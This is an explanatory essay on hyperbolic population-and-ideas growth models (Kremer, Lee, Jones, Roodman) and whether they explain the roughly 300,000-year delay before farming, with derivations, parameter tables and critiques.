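# Hyperbolic growth models and the long delay before human dominance

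## The long delay and the claim that it needs no special cause

In hyperbolic growth models, the growth rate of a population or an economy rises with its size. Economists apply these models to the whole of human history. Anatomically modern humans, whose skeletons broadly resemble those of people alive today, appeared about 300,000 years ago. The long delay is the period between their appearance and the start of farming, about 12,000 years ago. Cities, writing and industry followed in a small fraction of that time. Many scholars look for something that slowed human progress during the delay, or for something that ended it. The models imply that neither is necessary. A small population produces few new ideas, but those ideas let more people live, and more people produce more ideas, so growth is very slow for most of its course and then very fast.

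### The dates

The oldest fossils that researchers assign to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin* dates them to 315,000 years ago, plus or minus 34,000, and describes faces, jaws and teeth close to those of modern people but a braincase of an older shape. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) describes fossils from Casablanca that are about 773,000 years old and lie near the root of the human line, but it still treats the Jebel Irhoud people as the earliest members of the species. In eastern Africa the record starts with Omo I, an Ethiopian fossil for which *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* gives a minimum age of 233,000 years, plus or minus 22,000. Farming began after 96% of the species' history had passed if that history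 starts 300,000 years ago, and after 95% if it starts with Omo I.

Signs of symbolic behaviour appear early and gradually. People and their relatives in Africa and Europe were collecting and grinding ochre, an iron-rich pigment, 400,000 years ago, although some of it may have served as sunscreen, insect repellent or glue. D'Errico and Rigaud (2026), in *The Origins of Fashion*, date the consistent use of ochre for signalling to about 160,000 years ago. They give the same date for the first ornaments, seashells with natural holes that people in North Africa picked out and strung. *Paleolithic eyed needles and the evolution of dress* puts the region's earliest shell beads nearer to 142,000 years ago. About 70,000 years ago, someone at Blombos Cave in South Africa cut a pattern of crossing lines into a lump of ochre (Renfrew 2006, *Becoming Human*). The oldest known rock art, a hand stencil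 in a cave on the Indonesian island of Muna, off Sulawesi, is at least 67,800 years old, according to Griffith University.

Hunter-gatherers made all of these things. The first settled villages appeared in western Asia around 11,000 years ago, by Renfrew's account, and farming and herding soon accompanied them. The round figure of 12,000 years stands for a long process. *Harvesting cereals at Tappeh Sang-e Chakhmaq and the introduction of farming* spreads the shift from mobile foraging to settled farming in Southwest Asia over the period from about 13,000 to 7000 BCE. People elsewhere took up farming independently. *Unravelling domestication* dates the first evolutionary changes in northern Chinese millet to about 6,500 years ago and in central Chinese rice to about 6,000. Cities arose in Mesopotamia not long after 4000 BCE, and writing soon followed. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*,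 the historian Morris (2022) dates the large-scale use of fossil fuels to about 1800 CE, so the industrial age covers less than 0.1 percent of the species' history.

Estimates of world population show the same lopsided pattern. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) assembled a series that starts with 1 million people in 300,000 BC and reaches 4 million in 10,000 BC. The population doubled twice in those 290,000 years, then more than ten times in the next 12,000, reaching 5.3 billion in 1990. In the earliest part of the delay it grew by about 0.0004% a year, a rate that doubles a population in about 158,000 years. In the 1960s it grew by 2% a year, which doubles a population in 35 years. The oldest figures are very rough, but no plausible correction would remove the contrast.

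### The puzzle

The people who lived through the delay do not seem to have lacked intelligence. The braincases from Jebel Irhoud, at around 1,400 millilitres, fall within the present-day range, according to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018). Renfrew argues from genetics that a child born today would differ very little in innate capacity from one born 60,000 years ago. Human groups separated at about that time, and their descendants on every continent share the same capacity for language, so that capacity must have existed before the separation.

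That argument is stronger for 60,000 years ago than for 300,000. The Max Planck Society also reports that the braincase reached its rounded modern shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, and the researchers think the brain's organisation, and possibly its function, changed with it. A cautious reader might therefore count from 60,000 years ago, in which case farming began after 80% of the time had passed instead of 96%. The delay is then shorter but still needs explaining, because people with modern abilities hunted and gathered for about 48,000 years before farming began.

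Compound growth makes the slowness stranger than it first looks. In *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, the economists Dow and Reed (2008) point out that even a tiny steady growth rate would have transformed the world long before anyone farmed. They wrote before the older date for Jebel Irhoud was known, and took the delay to be 190,000 years. Over that span, a population growing by 0.01% a year, too little for anyone to notice in a lifetime, would multiply about 180 million times. The human population grew far less than that, so growth must have been much slower still, or reverses must have kept cancelling it. Any explanation also has to account for the later rise of the growth rate by a factor of several thousand.

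Morris disputes the common view that almost nothing happened before 1800. He estimated how much energy people captured per head since 14,000 BCE and found that it grew for most of that time, with growth speeding up after plough agriculture began and again after the first governments formed. He argues that earlier changes look flat because people plot them on the same scale as the twentieth century. This is a fair point about the last sixteen millennia, but it has little bearing on the long delay, nearly all of which came before 14,000 BCE.

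Some researchers hold that a late change in the brain or in language, perhaps only 40,000 years ago, first made modern behaviour possible. Others attribute the delay to the ice-age climate, whose large and frequent swings harmed human populations until about 11,600 years ago. People may also have lost skills about as fast as they gained them, and *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?* (Sterelny and Hiscock 2025) describes African toolkits that lasted for thousands of years and then vanished. The last explanation is a slow feedback between people and ideas, which Kremer modelled formally. It requires no event to start the acceleration.

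The disagreement is relevant to artificial intelligence. Some people cite the delay as evidence that intelligence alone achieves little, since humans had large brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they accomplished much. If the feedback account is right, the delay happened because there were few people and they had little earlier knowledge to build on, so it is weak evidence about what many intelligent machines could do.

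### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays the same, like a bank balance at a fixed rate of interest. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises as the quantity grows. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth that follows a particular rule:

growth rate = *s* × level^*B*

Here *s* is a constant and *B*, the scale effect, is a positive number. If *B* were 0, the growth rate would not depend on the level, and growth would be exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the level, and the result is the strict hyperbola. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and initially grow by 1% a year, compounded continuously.

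| Year | Exponential: the rate stays at 1% | Superexponential, not hyperbolic: the rate itself rises by 1% a year | Strict hyperbola: the rate is 1% times the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 5.6 | no finite value |

For the first 50 years the three are hard to tell apart. The hyperbola doubles in those 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 100 years. Mathematicians call the date at which such a formula reaches infinity a finite-time singularity. No population can become infinite, so the formula must stop working before then.

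Half of the hyperbola's course goes by before its first doubling. The same rule, with the same constant, produces every row of the column, both the long, nearly flat stretch and the steep rise after it. The rise therefore needs no event around year 90 to explain it, though someone looking back from year 99 might well search for one. In this sense, a long delay might need no special cause. Kremer found that the growth rate of world population was indeed roughly proportional to its level for most of history, until the recent slowdown.

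Real series are much bumpier than the formula's smooth curve, which can at best describe their underlying trend. By Morris's estimates, energy capture per head fell between about 100 and 600 CE and did not regain its Roman level until about 1100, in Song dynasty China.

### The Malthusian limit and nonrival ideas

The table shows what follows if growth speeds up as a population gets larger, but it doesn't explain why human populations would grow that way. The feedback account bases its explanation on two assumptions, one about food and one about ideas.

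The Malthusian limit, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, is the population that the available technology and land can feed. When a new crop or tool raises incomes, more children survive. Each person then has less land to work with, and income per head falls until the population stops growing. The lasting result is more people at about the old standard of living. For example, the potato, brought from the Americas, let European farmers feed more people from the same fields. *Prehistoric Plant Exploitation and Domestication* reports an estimate by the economists Nunn and Qian that the potato accounts for at least a quarter of population growth between 1700 and 1900.

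Scholars disagree about how strictly the limit held. The economic historian Greg Clark has claimed that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC. Morris replies that Malthus meant his rule to cover food, not manufactured goods. He estimates from excavated houses that prosperity in such goods roughly tripled in the four to six millennia before 1500 CE. The correction seems right, but it does little to weaken the feedback account, which requires that better ways of getting food led to more people. That is compatible with better houses.

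An idea is nonrival. Any number of people can use it at once, and developing it takes no more work when more people use it. A bone needle is a rival good because two people cannot sew with it at the same time, but the idea of giving a needle an eye is nonrival. Somebody in East Asia had worked out that idea by about 40,000 years ago, according to d'Errico and Rigaud's dating. Other people still had to hear of it before they could use it, and that could take a very long time. Eyed needles reached Europe only about 26,000 years ago.

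Nonrival ideas give large populations an advantage. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will make twice as many inventions, and each invention only has to be made once for everyone to use it. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes how rather weak individual intelligence, applied by a whole population over generations, can produce tools more sophisticated than any single genius could invent. Combined with the Malthusian limit, this creates a feedback loop in which a better way of getting food raises the population and the additional people have ideas of their own. By Kremer's figures, only 4 million people were alive to contribute ideas in 10,000 BC, and they were scattered across Africa, Eurasia, Australia and the Americas.

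## The theory: more people, more ideas, more people

The claim that larger populations invent more is older than the models built on it. Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, made it about modern industrial countries. He thought other writers at the time dwelt too much on the dangers of population growth. He assumed that a fixed fraction of people are born with exceptional gifts. Purely as an illustration, he put geniuses at 0.05% of the population, and people with a clearly above-average capacity for useful discovery at a further 10%. If the population doubles, and the newcomers are raised and educated as well as everyone else, the number of geniuses doubles too. Their discoveries benefit people everywhere, not only in their own country.

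Kuznets expected a doubling of population to more than double the output of new knowledge. He argued that discoveries in one field help others, as chemistry helps physics, so a larger group of researchers leaves fewer gaps between fields. He also thought creative people do better in close contact with others like them, which he saw as the reason intellectual progress has come mostly from large cities. He saw little danger that discoveries would run out, because the universe is vast compared with what people know about it. He called the argument "venturesome" and acknowledged that one weak spot was its implication that better training could not make up for having fewer people.

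The economist Julian Simon developed the same view in the 1970s and 1980s, and Kremer took it from both of them. His basic model uses a more modest version, in which each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on population size. A different tradition, going back to the economist Ester Boserup, holds that people adopt new methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer objects that incomes and the pace of invention rose together over most of history, whereas Boserup's view implies that rising incomes should have made people try less hard.

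### Kremer's model, line by line

The model starts with what people produce:

*Y* = *A* × *p*^α × *T*^(1−α)

Here *Y* is total output, which in prehistory was largely food, *A* is the level of technology, *p* is the number of people and *T* is the amount of land. The exponent α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much output rises when more people work the same land. If α is 2/3, 1% more people produce only about 0.67% more output. The other exponent, 1−α, is called land's share because landowners would receive that fraction of output if they rented out their land in a competitive market. Hunter-gatherers paid no rent, but 1−α still measures how much crowding reduced their output per person.

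Kremer treats the amount of land as fixed and sets it equal to 1. Dividing output by the number of people then gives income per person, *y*:

*y* = *A* / *p*^(1−α)

Better technology raises income and more people lower it. Now the Malthusian limit comes in. Kremer writes ȳ for the level of income at which births just balance deaths, and assumes that population adjusts at once, so that income always equals ȳ. Solving for the population gives:

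*p* = (*A* / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With a land share of 1/3, the outer exponent is 3, so a doubling of technology multiplies the population by eight. The increase is this large because each doubling of the population cuts income per person by only about a fifth, so it takes three doublings to use up the gain from better technology.

The next line describes invention. Ideas are nonrival and each person is equally likely to have one, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people:

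growth rate of *A* = *g* × *p*

The constant *g* is research productivity per person. A less obvious assumption in this line is that an invention raises technology by a fixed percentage, not a fixed amount. Kremer justifies this by arguing that existing technology helps people produce ideas just as it helps them produce goods.

Only the combination remains. Because population varies with technology to the power 1/(1−α), its growth rate is 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology. Putting *g* × *p* in place of the latter gives:

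growth rate of *p* = [*g* / (1−α)] × *p*

This is the strict hyperbola, with a scale effect *B* of 1. The result depends on the invention line. If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population, the same Malthusian reasoning would yield ordinary exponential growth. In biologists' models of animals with a limited food supply, the growth rate falls as numbers rise, because the animals approach a population limit they cannot raise. In Kremer's model, people raise that limit through invention, and a larger population raises it faster.

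### Two objections to the basic model

Population takes time to adjust. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated how fast it did so, using English wages and population figures from 1250 onwards. They found that a doubling of real incomes added only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade to population growth, and that half of the gap left by a plague remained more than a hundred years later. A lag of a century or two is a serious correction for medieval history but hardly matters for the long delay, when the population took something like 158,000 years to double. More generally, Kremer points out that assuming instant adjustment works while technology changes slowly compared with population, but fails once technology speeds up.

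Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested the Malthusian step separately from the step about invention. If the Malthusian step is right, better technology should have made places more densely populated but no richer per person. They found broadly this pattern for the centuries before 1500.

The other objection is that large, poor countries have not been the most inventive ones in modern times. Kremer accepts that poverty may make people less inventive, and asks how strong the effect would have to be to undo his result. With a land share of 1/3, a sudden addition of people would slow technological change only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income, which seems very steep. In any case, population in the model normally grows because technology has improved, and this growth brings income back down to ȳ but not below it. Inventiveness per head therefore stays the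 same over the long run, even if it depends on income. The objection is a good reason not to compare countries at a single date, but it does little to weaken a theory about the whole world over thousands of generations.

### A more general rule for invention

The weakest part of the basic model is the assumption that every invention adds the same percentage. Perhaps people make the easy discoveries first. Or perhaps inventions help with later inventions so much that the percentages grow. Kremer therefore also works with a more flexible rule, which the economist Charles Jones had proposed:

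new technology per year = *g* × *p*^ψ × *A*^φ

The exponent ψ (psi) describes how invention changes with the number of people. If ψ is 1, twice as many people produce twice as much new technology. A value below 1 means that people partly duplicate one another's work, while a value above 1 means that they benefit from contact and specialisation, as Kuznets expected.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how much past ideas help or hinder the discovery of new ones. If φ is 1, they help enough that a given population raises the level of technology by the same percentage each year, as in the basic model. If φ is 0, the population adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. If φ is negative, even the absolute amount shrinks as technology advances.

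To find the growth rate of technology, divide both sides by *A*:

growth rate of *A* = *g* × *p*^ψ / *A*^(1−φ)

The Malthusian limit ties *A* to *p*. Since income always returns to ȳ, technology must equal ȳ × *p*^(1−α). Substituting this for *A*, and again multiplying by 1/(1−α) to get from technology to population, leaves a constant times a single power of *p*:

growth rate of *p* = constant × *p*^*B*, where *B* = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

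The formula for *B* combines two opposing effects. More people make more inventions, which ψ measures. But the population grew only because technology had already advanced, and that advance may make the next percentage gain harder. The term (1−α)(1−φ) measures this second effect. It is large when ideas quickly get harder to find (a low φ). It is also large when land matters a lot (a low α), because a given increase in population then requires a bigger advance in technology, which uses up more of the easy ideas.

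Growth accelerates if *B* is above 0, even if it is below 1. In a comment on Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the economist David Roodman stresses that any positive *B* produces a singularity if nothing interrupts the process. A lower *B* only makes the acceleration gentler. When the population doubles, its growth rate also doubles if *B* is 1, and rises by 59% if *B* is 2/3.

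A *B* of 1 does not by itself show that population drives invention. Kremer points out that with a land share of 1/3, the formula also gives 1 if ψ is 0 and φ is 4. In that case, the number of people has no effect on technology. Existing technology speeds up further technological growth, and population grows as a result. World population would have grown the same way over the centuries under either explanation. Kremer rejects this alternative because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, which should have made it grow eight times as fast if φ were 4, and no such acceleration occurred. He rejects any φ above 1 for a similar reason, since growth would then keep speeding up even with a constant population. The value of φ may have been high in the distant past and fallen later, but Kremer finds this less plausible than a theory in which invention depends on the number of people.

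Definitions of φ differ across the literature. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses the letter for Jones's φ minus 1, because he makes research depend on output, which already includes one factor of technology. His −0.5 is therefore Jones's 0.5. With ψ at 1 and a land share of 1/3, Jones's 0.5 gives a *B* of 0.83, but putting Roodman's −0.5 into the same formula without converting it would give 0.5. All values of φ here follow Jones's definition.

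### When the model accelerates and when it does not

The strength of the feedback depends on numbers that nobody has measured for prehistory. Kremer calls a land share of one third a generous estimate, because landlords usually took less than half of the crop from tenants who paid in produce, and even very poor people spend some of their effort on things other than farming, such as clothing and shelter. He also considers a land share of 0.1 in a version of the model that includes capital, such as tools and buildings. The land share is smaller in that version because capital, unlike land, can grow along with the population. The formula for *B* stays the same except that it uses the smaller share.

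In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) sets φ to −2.1, an estimate that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues derived from twentieth-century American research. With ψ set to 1, three cases show how much the value of φ matters.

- **Land share 1/3, φ = 0.** The drag is 1/3 × 1, so *B* is 2/3. Growth accelerates, though less sharply than in the basic model.
- **Land share 1/3, φ = −2.1.** The drag is 1/3 × 3.1, or about 1.03, so *B* is about −0.03. Each doubling of the population lowers its growth rate by about 2%. The population goes on growing, but it never accelerates.
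- **Land share 0.1, φ = −2.1.** The drag is only 0.31, so *B* is about 0.7, and growth accelerates again.

This is why Garfinkel warns that, with more recent data for a key parameter, the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth at all. The warning applies even if one accepts that growth sped up for 300,000 years. If *B* were zero or negative, the feedback between people and ideas could not explain that acceleration, because each generation's larger population would at most make up for the greater difficulty of finding the next idea.

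Davidson is more optimistic. With φ at −2.1, growth accelerates if land's share is below about one third, which he finds plausible because Kremer gave one third as a high estimate. He concludes that such models comfortably predict accelerating growth even with this pessimistic φ. "Comfortably" seems too strong, because the condition narrowly fails at Kremer's estimate.

More recent evidence also suggests that one third is not an upper bound. The Black Death killed a large part of England's population and left the land untouched, so Bouscasse and colleagues could compare wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s to see how strongly crowding had held wages down. They found that wages rose by about 0.7% for each 1% fall in population. Allowing for the limits on replacing land with labour, they estimate a land share of 0.46. The table gives *B* for this land share and for Kremer's two,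 again with ψ at 1. It includes the φ of 0.5 that Jones chose in a later model of long-run growth.

| Returns to past ideas (φ) | Land share 0.1 | Land share 1/3 | Land share 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the basic model) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (Jones's choice for long-run history) | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| −2.1 (modern research) | 0.69 | −0.03 | −0.43 |

Arguably the formula should use 0.7 instead of 0.46, because the derivation depends on how fast income falls as population grows. *B* would then be 0.3 if φ is 0, and about −1.2 if φ is −2.1. But plague survivors inherited more animals, tools and buildings per head as well as more land, so the rise in their wages probably overstates the effect of land alone. England's farmers are in any case an imperfect guide to people who lived on wild plants and animals. Those people had little capital, and a land share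 as low as 0.1 is hard to believe for them.

Whether growth accelerates depends more on φ than on land. With φ at 0 or above, it accelerates in every column of the table, but with φ at −2.1 it accelerates only if land is unimportant. Estimates of φ differ because they use different measures of the input to invention. If the input grows at a steady rate, technology in Jones's equation eventually grows at ψ/(1−φ) times that rate, and the model accelerates whenever land's share is smaller than this ratio. Kremer used population as the input. He assumed that it grew by 1% a year in the leading modern economies while technology grew by 2%, so his ratio is 2, which is higher than any possible land share. His population data also suggested that *B* was about 1, and adding that requirement gave him 2/5 for φ and 6/5 for ψ. The modern estimate uses research effort as the input. Effort had to grow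 about 3.1 times as fast as productivity, so the ratio is 0.32.

Research effort looks like the better measure of how hard ideas are to find. If a growing share of people work as researchers, Kremer's method attributes their extra inventions to population growth, which makes ideas appear easier to find than they are. But the estimate of −2.1 describes laboratories and engineering departments in a rich country, so it may be a poor guide to how hard it was for people who already had nets to invent a fish trap. According to Davidson, Jones tried several values and kept 0.5 because it seemed to fit long-run history best, so it cannot count as independent evidence that the theory explains that history. The theory shows that a feedback between people and ideas can accelerate, but whether it must have done so in prehistory depends on the true value of this parameter, which nobody knows.

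### Lee's version: acceleration without a singularity

Kremer adapted his model from one that the economist Ronald Lee had published in 1988, with the same mixture of technology, people and fixed land. In Lee's model population approaches the Malthusian limit gradually, and the rule for invention is different:

growth rate of *A* = constant × log *p*

In Kremer's basic model, doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology, but in Lee's it only adds a fixed amount to that rate, because Lee uses the logarithm of population. As Roodman explains, the logarithms of population and technology in Lee's model follow exponential curves, so population and technology are exponentials of exponentials. Their growth accelerates forever, but both remain finite at every date.

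An example shows why. For simplicity, suppose that population is always at the Malthusian limit in both models, that it starts at twice the level at which technology would stand still in Lee's model, and that the first doubling takes 1,000 years. In Kremer's model, the next three doublings take 500, 250 and 125 years, and the total never exceeds 2,000 years, however many doublings follow. In Lee's, they take about 585, 415 and 322 years. These times also shrink, but so slowly that their sum has no upper limit. The first 1,023 doublings take 10,000 years.

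Lee's rule avoids predicting an infinite population, but in this simplified form it does not easily produce a long delay. By Kremer's figures, world population rose about 3,000-fold between 300,000 BC and 1960, and its growth rate rose about 4,600-fold. A growth rate proportional to population would nearly match that increase. A growth rate proportional to the logarithm of population would match it only if the population in 300,000 BC happened to be less than 0.2% above the level at which technology stood still, and a theory meant to work without special causes can hardly rely on such a coincidence.

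### What the theory assumes about people in prehistory

Kremer's population series begins a million years ago with *Homo erectus*, because this earlier species made tools. His model assumes they were as inventive per head as people today. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, finds this hard to accept, because the human braincase has grown from about 900 to 1,350 cubic centimetres since then. He and two co-authors built a version of the model in which inventiveness evolves. A larger population has more mutations for natural selection to work on, so population growth brings more inventors and, eventually, better ones. In this version, evolution contributes less and less to the acceleration over time, and almost nothing by the time the population explodes.

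The criticism applies mainly to the 700,000 years before the long delay. Braincase size at Jebel Irhoud was already within the present-day range, although braincase shape kept changing. If inventiveness rose during the delay, growth early in the delay would have been even slower than the basic model implies, and some of the later acceleration would be due to biology rather than population size.

Garfinkel uses a thought experiment to show how strong the assumption is, though he admits that it stretches the theory unfairly. In it, the Earth of 10,000 BC is much larger and has room for as many hunter-gatherers as there are people today. If φ is even slightly below 1, these hunter-gatherers would soon make faster progress than the modern world does, because they would have as many minds working on easier problems. Many readers will doubt this because the hunter-gatherers would lack schools,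 writing, markets and laboratories. Roodman answers that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, because they affect how much people can produce from given resources. More people also means more societies that try out different arrangements and set an example to others. Garfinkel is not convinced that institutions accumulate as inventions do, and suspects that deeper structural forces shape them. His doubt is reasonable, because the more broadly "technology" is defined, the less obvious it is that twice as many people will produce twice as much of it.

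The model also requires ideas to spread, but they can spread slowly. Kremer allows for an "arbitrarily long lag" and gives the examples of fire, iron tools and the domestication of the dog, which all had thousands of years to spread. Because ideas spread between countries, he does not expect populous countries to be the richest. Belgium has far fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but Belgians can use inventions from many other countries. During the long delay, even the roughly 14,000 years between the first eyed needles in East Asia and the first in Europe would be a short lag compared with the time the population took to double.

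If the world's population were split into ten equal groups with no contact, each group would have only its own members' ideas, and in the basic model each would grow at a tenth of the rate of a connected world of the same total size. So for much of prehistory, the total population may overstate the number of people whose ideas could ever reach one another.

Land was not really fixed either. People settled Australia and the Americas during the delay, and population could grow there without better ways of getting food. Kremer suggests that this and biological evolution may explain why early growth was somewhat faster than his equation implies. Some of the expansion still depended on technology, since people needed boats to reach Australia.

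Finally, the basic model assumes that people never lose knowledge. A plague does little lasting harm in the model, because the survivors keep what they know and the population returns to the same limit. A lasting loss of the capacity to feed people is much worse. Collins notes that if a change in climate cuts the number of people the land can support, growth falls back to the pace it had when the population was last that small, and a population that suffers repeated shocks of this kind may never become large. Losing skills would have the same effect, and Kremer concedes that in a small enough population it could stop or reverse progress. He sets this possibility aside in a footnote as relevant to a few isolated places but not to the world as a whole.

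## How long a delay the model predicts

In Kremer's basic model, two numbers determine the length of the delay: how many people are alive at the start, and how strongly the growth rate responds to population. Write *k* for the second number, which stands for *g* / (1−α), so that the growth rate is *k* × *p*. The population then gains *k* × *p*² people a year. Its reciprocal, 1/*p*, then falls by *k* every year, because a small increase in *p* lowers 1/*p* by that increase divided by *p*². The reciprocal goes down in a straight line, and the population becomes infinite when the line reaches zero:

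years left = 1 / (*k* × *p*)

When the population doubles, its reciprocal halves, so each doubling takes half of the remaining time. Downey (2023), in *The World Population Singularity*, describes this as a doubling time that falls linearly. The doubling time shrinks by half a year with each year that passes.

In the strict hyperbola, every doubling of the population takes the same number of person-years, 0.693/*k*, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A million people live a billion person-years in a thousand years, and a billion people do so in one year. A doubling can therefore take a small population 100,000 years and a large one a few decades.

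### The predicted wait and the actual one

Kremer estimated *k* by regressing growth rates on population levels over a million years, and found that each additional billion people raised the growth rate by 0.524 percentage points a year, so 1/*k* is about 191 billion person-years. Dividing this by the population at any date gives the predicted wait from that date.

The comparison also needs an end date, since no population ever became infinite. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), points out that *Doomsday* gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. *Global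 Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the fitted date as 2026.87 and the constant as 179 billion person-years, close to Kremer's. Growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s, so the date only shows when the population would have become infinite if the earlier trend had continued.

Kremer did not publish the waits in the next table. They follow from dividing 191 billion person-years by the populations he lists.

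| Starting date | Population | Predicted wait (years) | Actual wait to 2027 (years) | Predicted ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 million | 191,000 | 302,000 | 0.6 |
| 25,000 BC | 3.34 million | 57,000 | 27,000 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 48,000 | 12,000 | 4.0 |
| 4000 BC | 7 million | 27,000 | 6,000 | 4.5 |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 1,100 | 2,000 | 0.6 |
| 1800 | 900 million | 212 | 227 | 0.9 |

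These predictions are all within a factor of five of the actual waits, which vary by a factor of more than a thousand. That is a good result for a formula with one constant. According to the formula, a million people should have had to wait hundreds of thousands of years.

The first row is also closer to a real prediction than it may appear, because the prehistoric estimates barely affect the slope of Kremer's line. Population and its growth rate were both near zero throughout that period. When Kremer left out everything before 200 BC, his constant rose only from 0.524% to 0.537%, which would shorten the predicted wait, counted from 300,000 BC, to about 186,000 years. Growth over the last two thousand years is therefore enough to predict a delay of roughly the right length. The 1800 row is much weaker evidence, because Kremer fitted the line to data that included the growth after 1800.

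The errors do not look random, though. A curve that passed through 1 million people in 300,000 BC would have reached infinity by about 109,000 BC. One that passed through 4 million in 10,000 BC would reach it around AD 37,700. Farming and industry therefore came much later than the formula predicts from the population in 300,000 BC, and much earlier than it predicts from the population in 10,000 BC.

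### How much depends on the scale effect

All of these waits assume that the scale effect *B* is 1. If growth follows the more general rule, the time left is

years left = 1 / (*B* × current growth rate)

and each doubling takes 2^(−*B*) times as long as the one before. Roodman estimates a *B* of 0.55 for gross world product since 10,000 BCE, and a similar value for population. With that *B*, each doubling takes about 0.68 times as long as the last, and the first uses up only 32% of the total time.

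A smaller *B* makes the acceleration gentler, but it shortens the delay if the modern end of the curve stays where it is. Growth rates then fall more slowly going back in time, so a small early population is already growing fairly fast. The next table shows how long 1 million people would have needed, assuming that 900 million people in 1800 had 227 years left.

| Scale effect (*B*) | Each doubling relative to the one before | Time used by the first doubling | Wait from 1 million people (years) |
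|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.68 | 32% | 9,600 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 43% | 52,000 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 204,000 |
| 1.2 | 0.44 | 56% | 800,000 |

Matching the actual 302,000 years requires a *B* of about 1.06. With a *B* of 0.55, the long delay almost disappears, and a million people would have gone from hunting and gathering to the modern explosion in less time than has passed since farming began. Roodman's full model also includes random shocks and a steady loss of productive capacity, which slows early growth, so this isn't his own prediction. Even so, he concedes that the full model has trouble reproducing "a million years of near-stasis and a few millennia of explosion".

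So a simple feedback explains a delay this long only if *B* is close to 1, not just positive. If φ is 0 and the land share is one third, for example, *B* is 0.67, and the same calculation gives a wait of about 21,000 years.

### Growth per person-year

The strict hyperbola assumes that *k* is constant, so each billion person-years should raise the population by the same percentage in every period, about 0.52% by Kremer's estimate. The next table tests this for each period using his population figures. Only three of them cover the long delay (300,000, 25,000 and 10,000 BC), so the calculation assumes steady percentage growth between neighbouring dates. Growth here means the increase in the natural logarithm of population, which for small changes is nearly the same as the percentage increase.

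| Period | Billions of person-years | Doublings | Billions of person-years per doubling | Growth per billion person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000–10,000 BC | 588 | 2.0 | 294 | 0.24% |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 201 | 5.4 | 37 | 1.87% |
| AD 1–1900 | 675 | 3.3 | 207 | 0.33% |
| 1900–1990 | 248 | 1.7 | 145 | 0.48% |
| Whole span | 1,712 | 12.4 | 138 | 0.50% |

The long delay covers 96% of the years since 300,000 BC but only about a third of the person-years lived up to 1990. Measuring time in person-years explains much of the puzzle, because very few people were alive, and so very little human thinking was done, in each millennium of the delay. Some of the puzzle remains, because at the average growth rate per person-year for the whole span, the delay's 588 billion person-years should have multiplied the population by about 19, but it only quadrupled.

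Growth per person-year averaged 0.50% over the whole span, very close to Kremer's 0.524%. But it was about eight times as high from 10,000 BC to AD 1 as during the delay, and after AD 1 it fell by more than four fifths.

Growth per billion person-years increased some time after the first farms. It was about 1% between 10,000 and 5000 BC and reached nearly 7% between 4000 and 3000 BC, when the population doubled from 7 million to 14 million, growing by 0.069% a year. Between AD 1 and 1000, the population grew by only 0.044% a year, although at least twelve times as many people were alive. A model in which the growth rate simply rises with population cannot produce both annual rates.

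Changing *B* does not solve the problem. Between 300,000 and 10,000 BC, the population rose fourfold while the time left until 2027 shrank by a factor of 25, which would require a *B* of about 2.3. From then until 1800, the population rose 225-fold while the time left shrank by a factor of 53, which implies a *B* of about 0.73. A value below 1 would help explain why growth per person-year fell after AD 1, since new ideas would have become harder to find. But it would also make the low growth per person-year during the delay harder to explain, because ideas should have been easiest to find then.

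Isolation could explain some of the low figure. Eight equal groups that first made contact when farming began would produce the whole eightfold rise. But the Americas stayed cut off from the Old World until long after farming began, so the real increase in contact was smaller than in this example.

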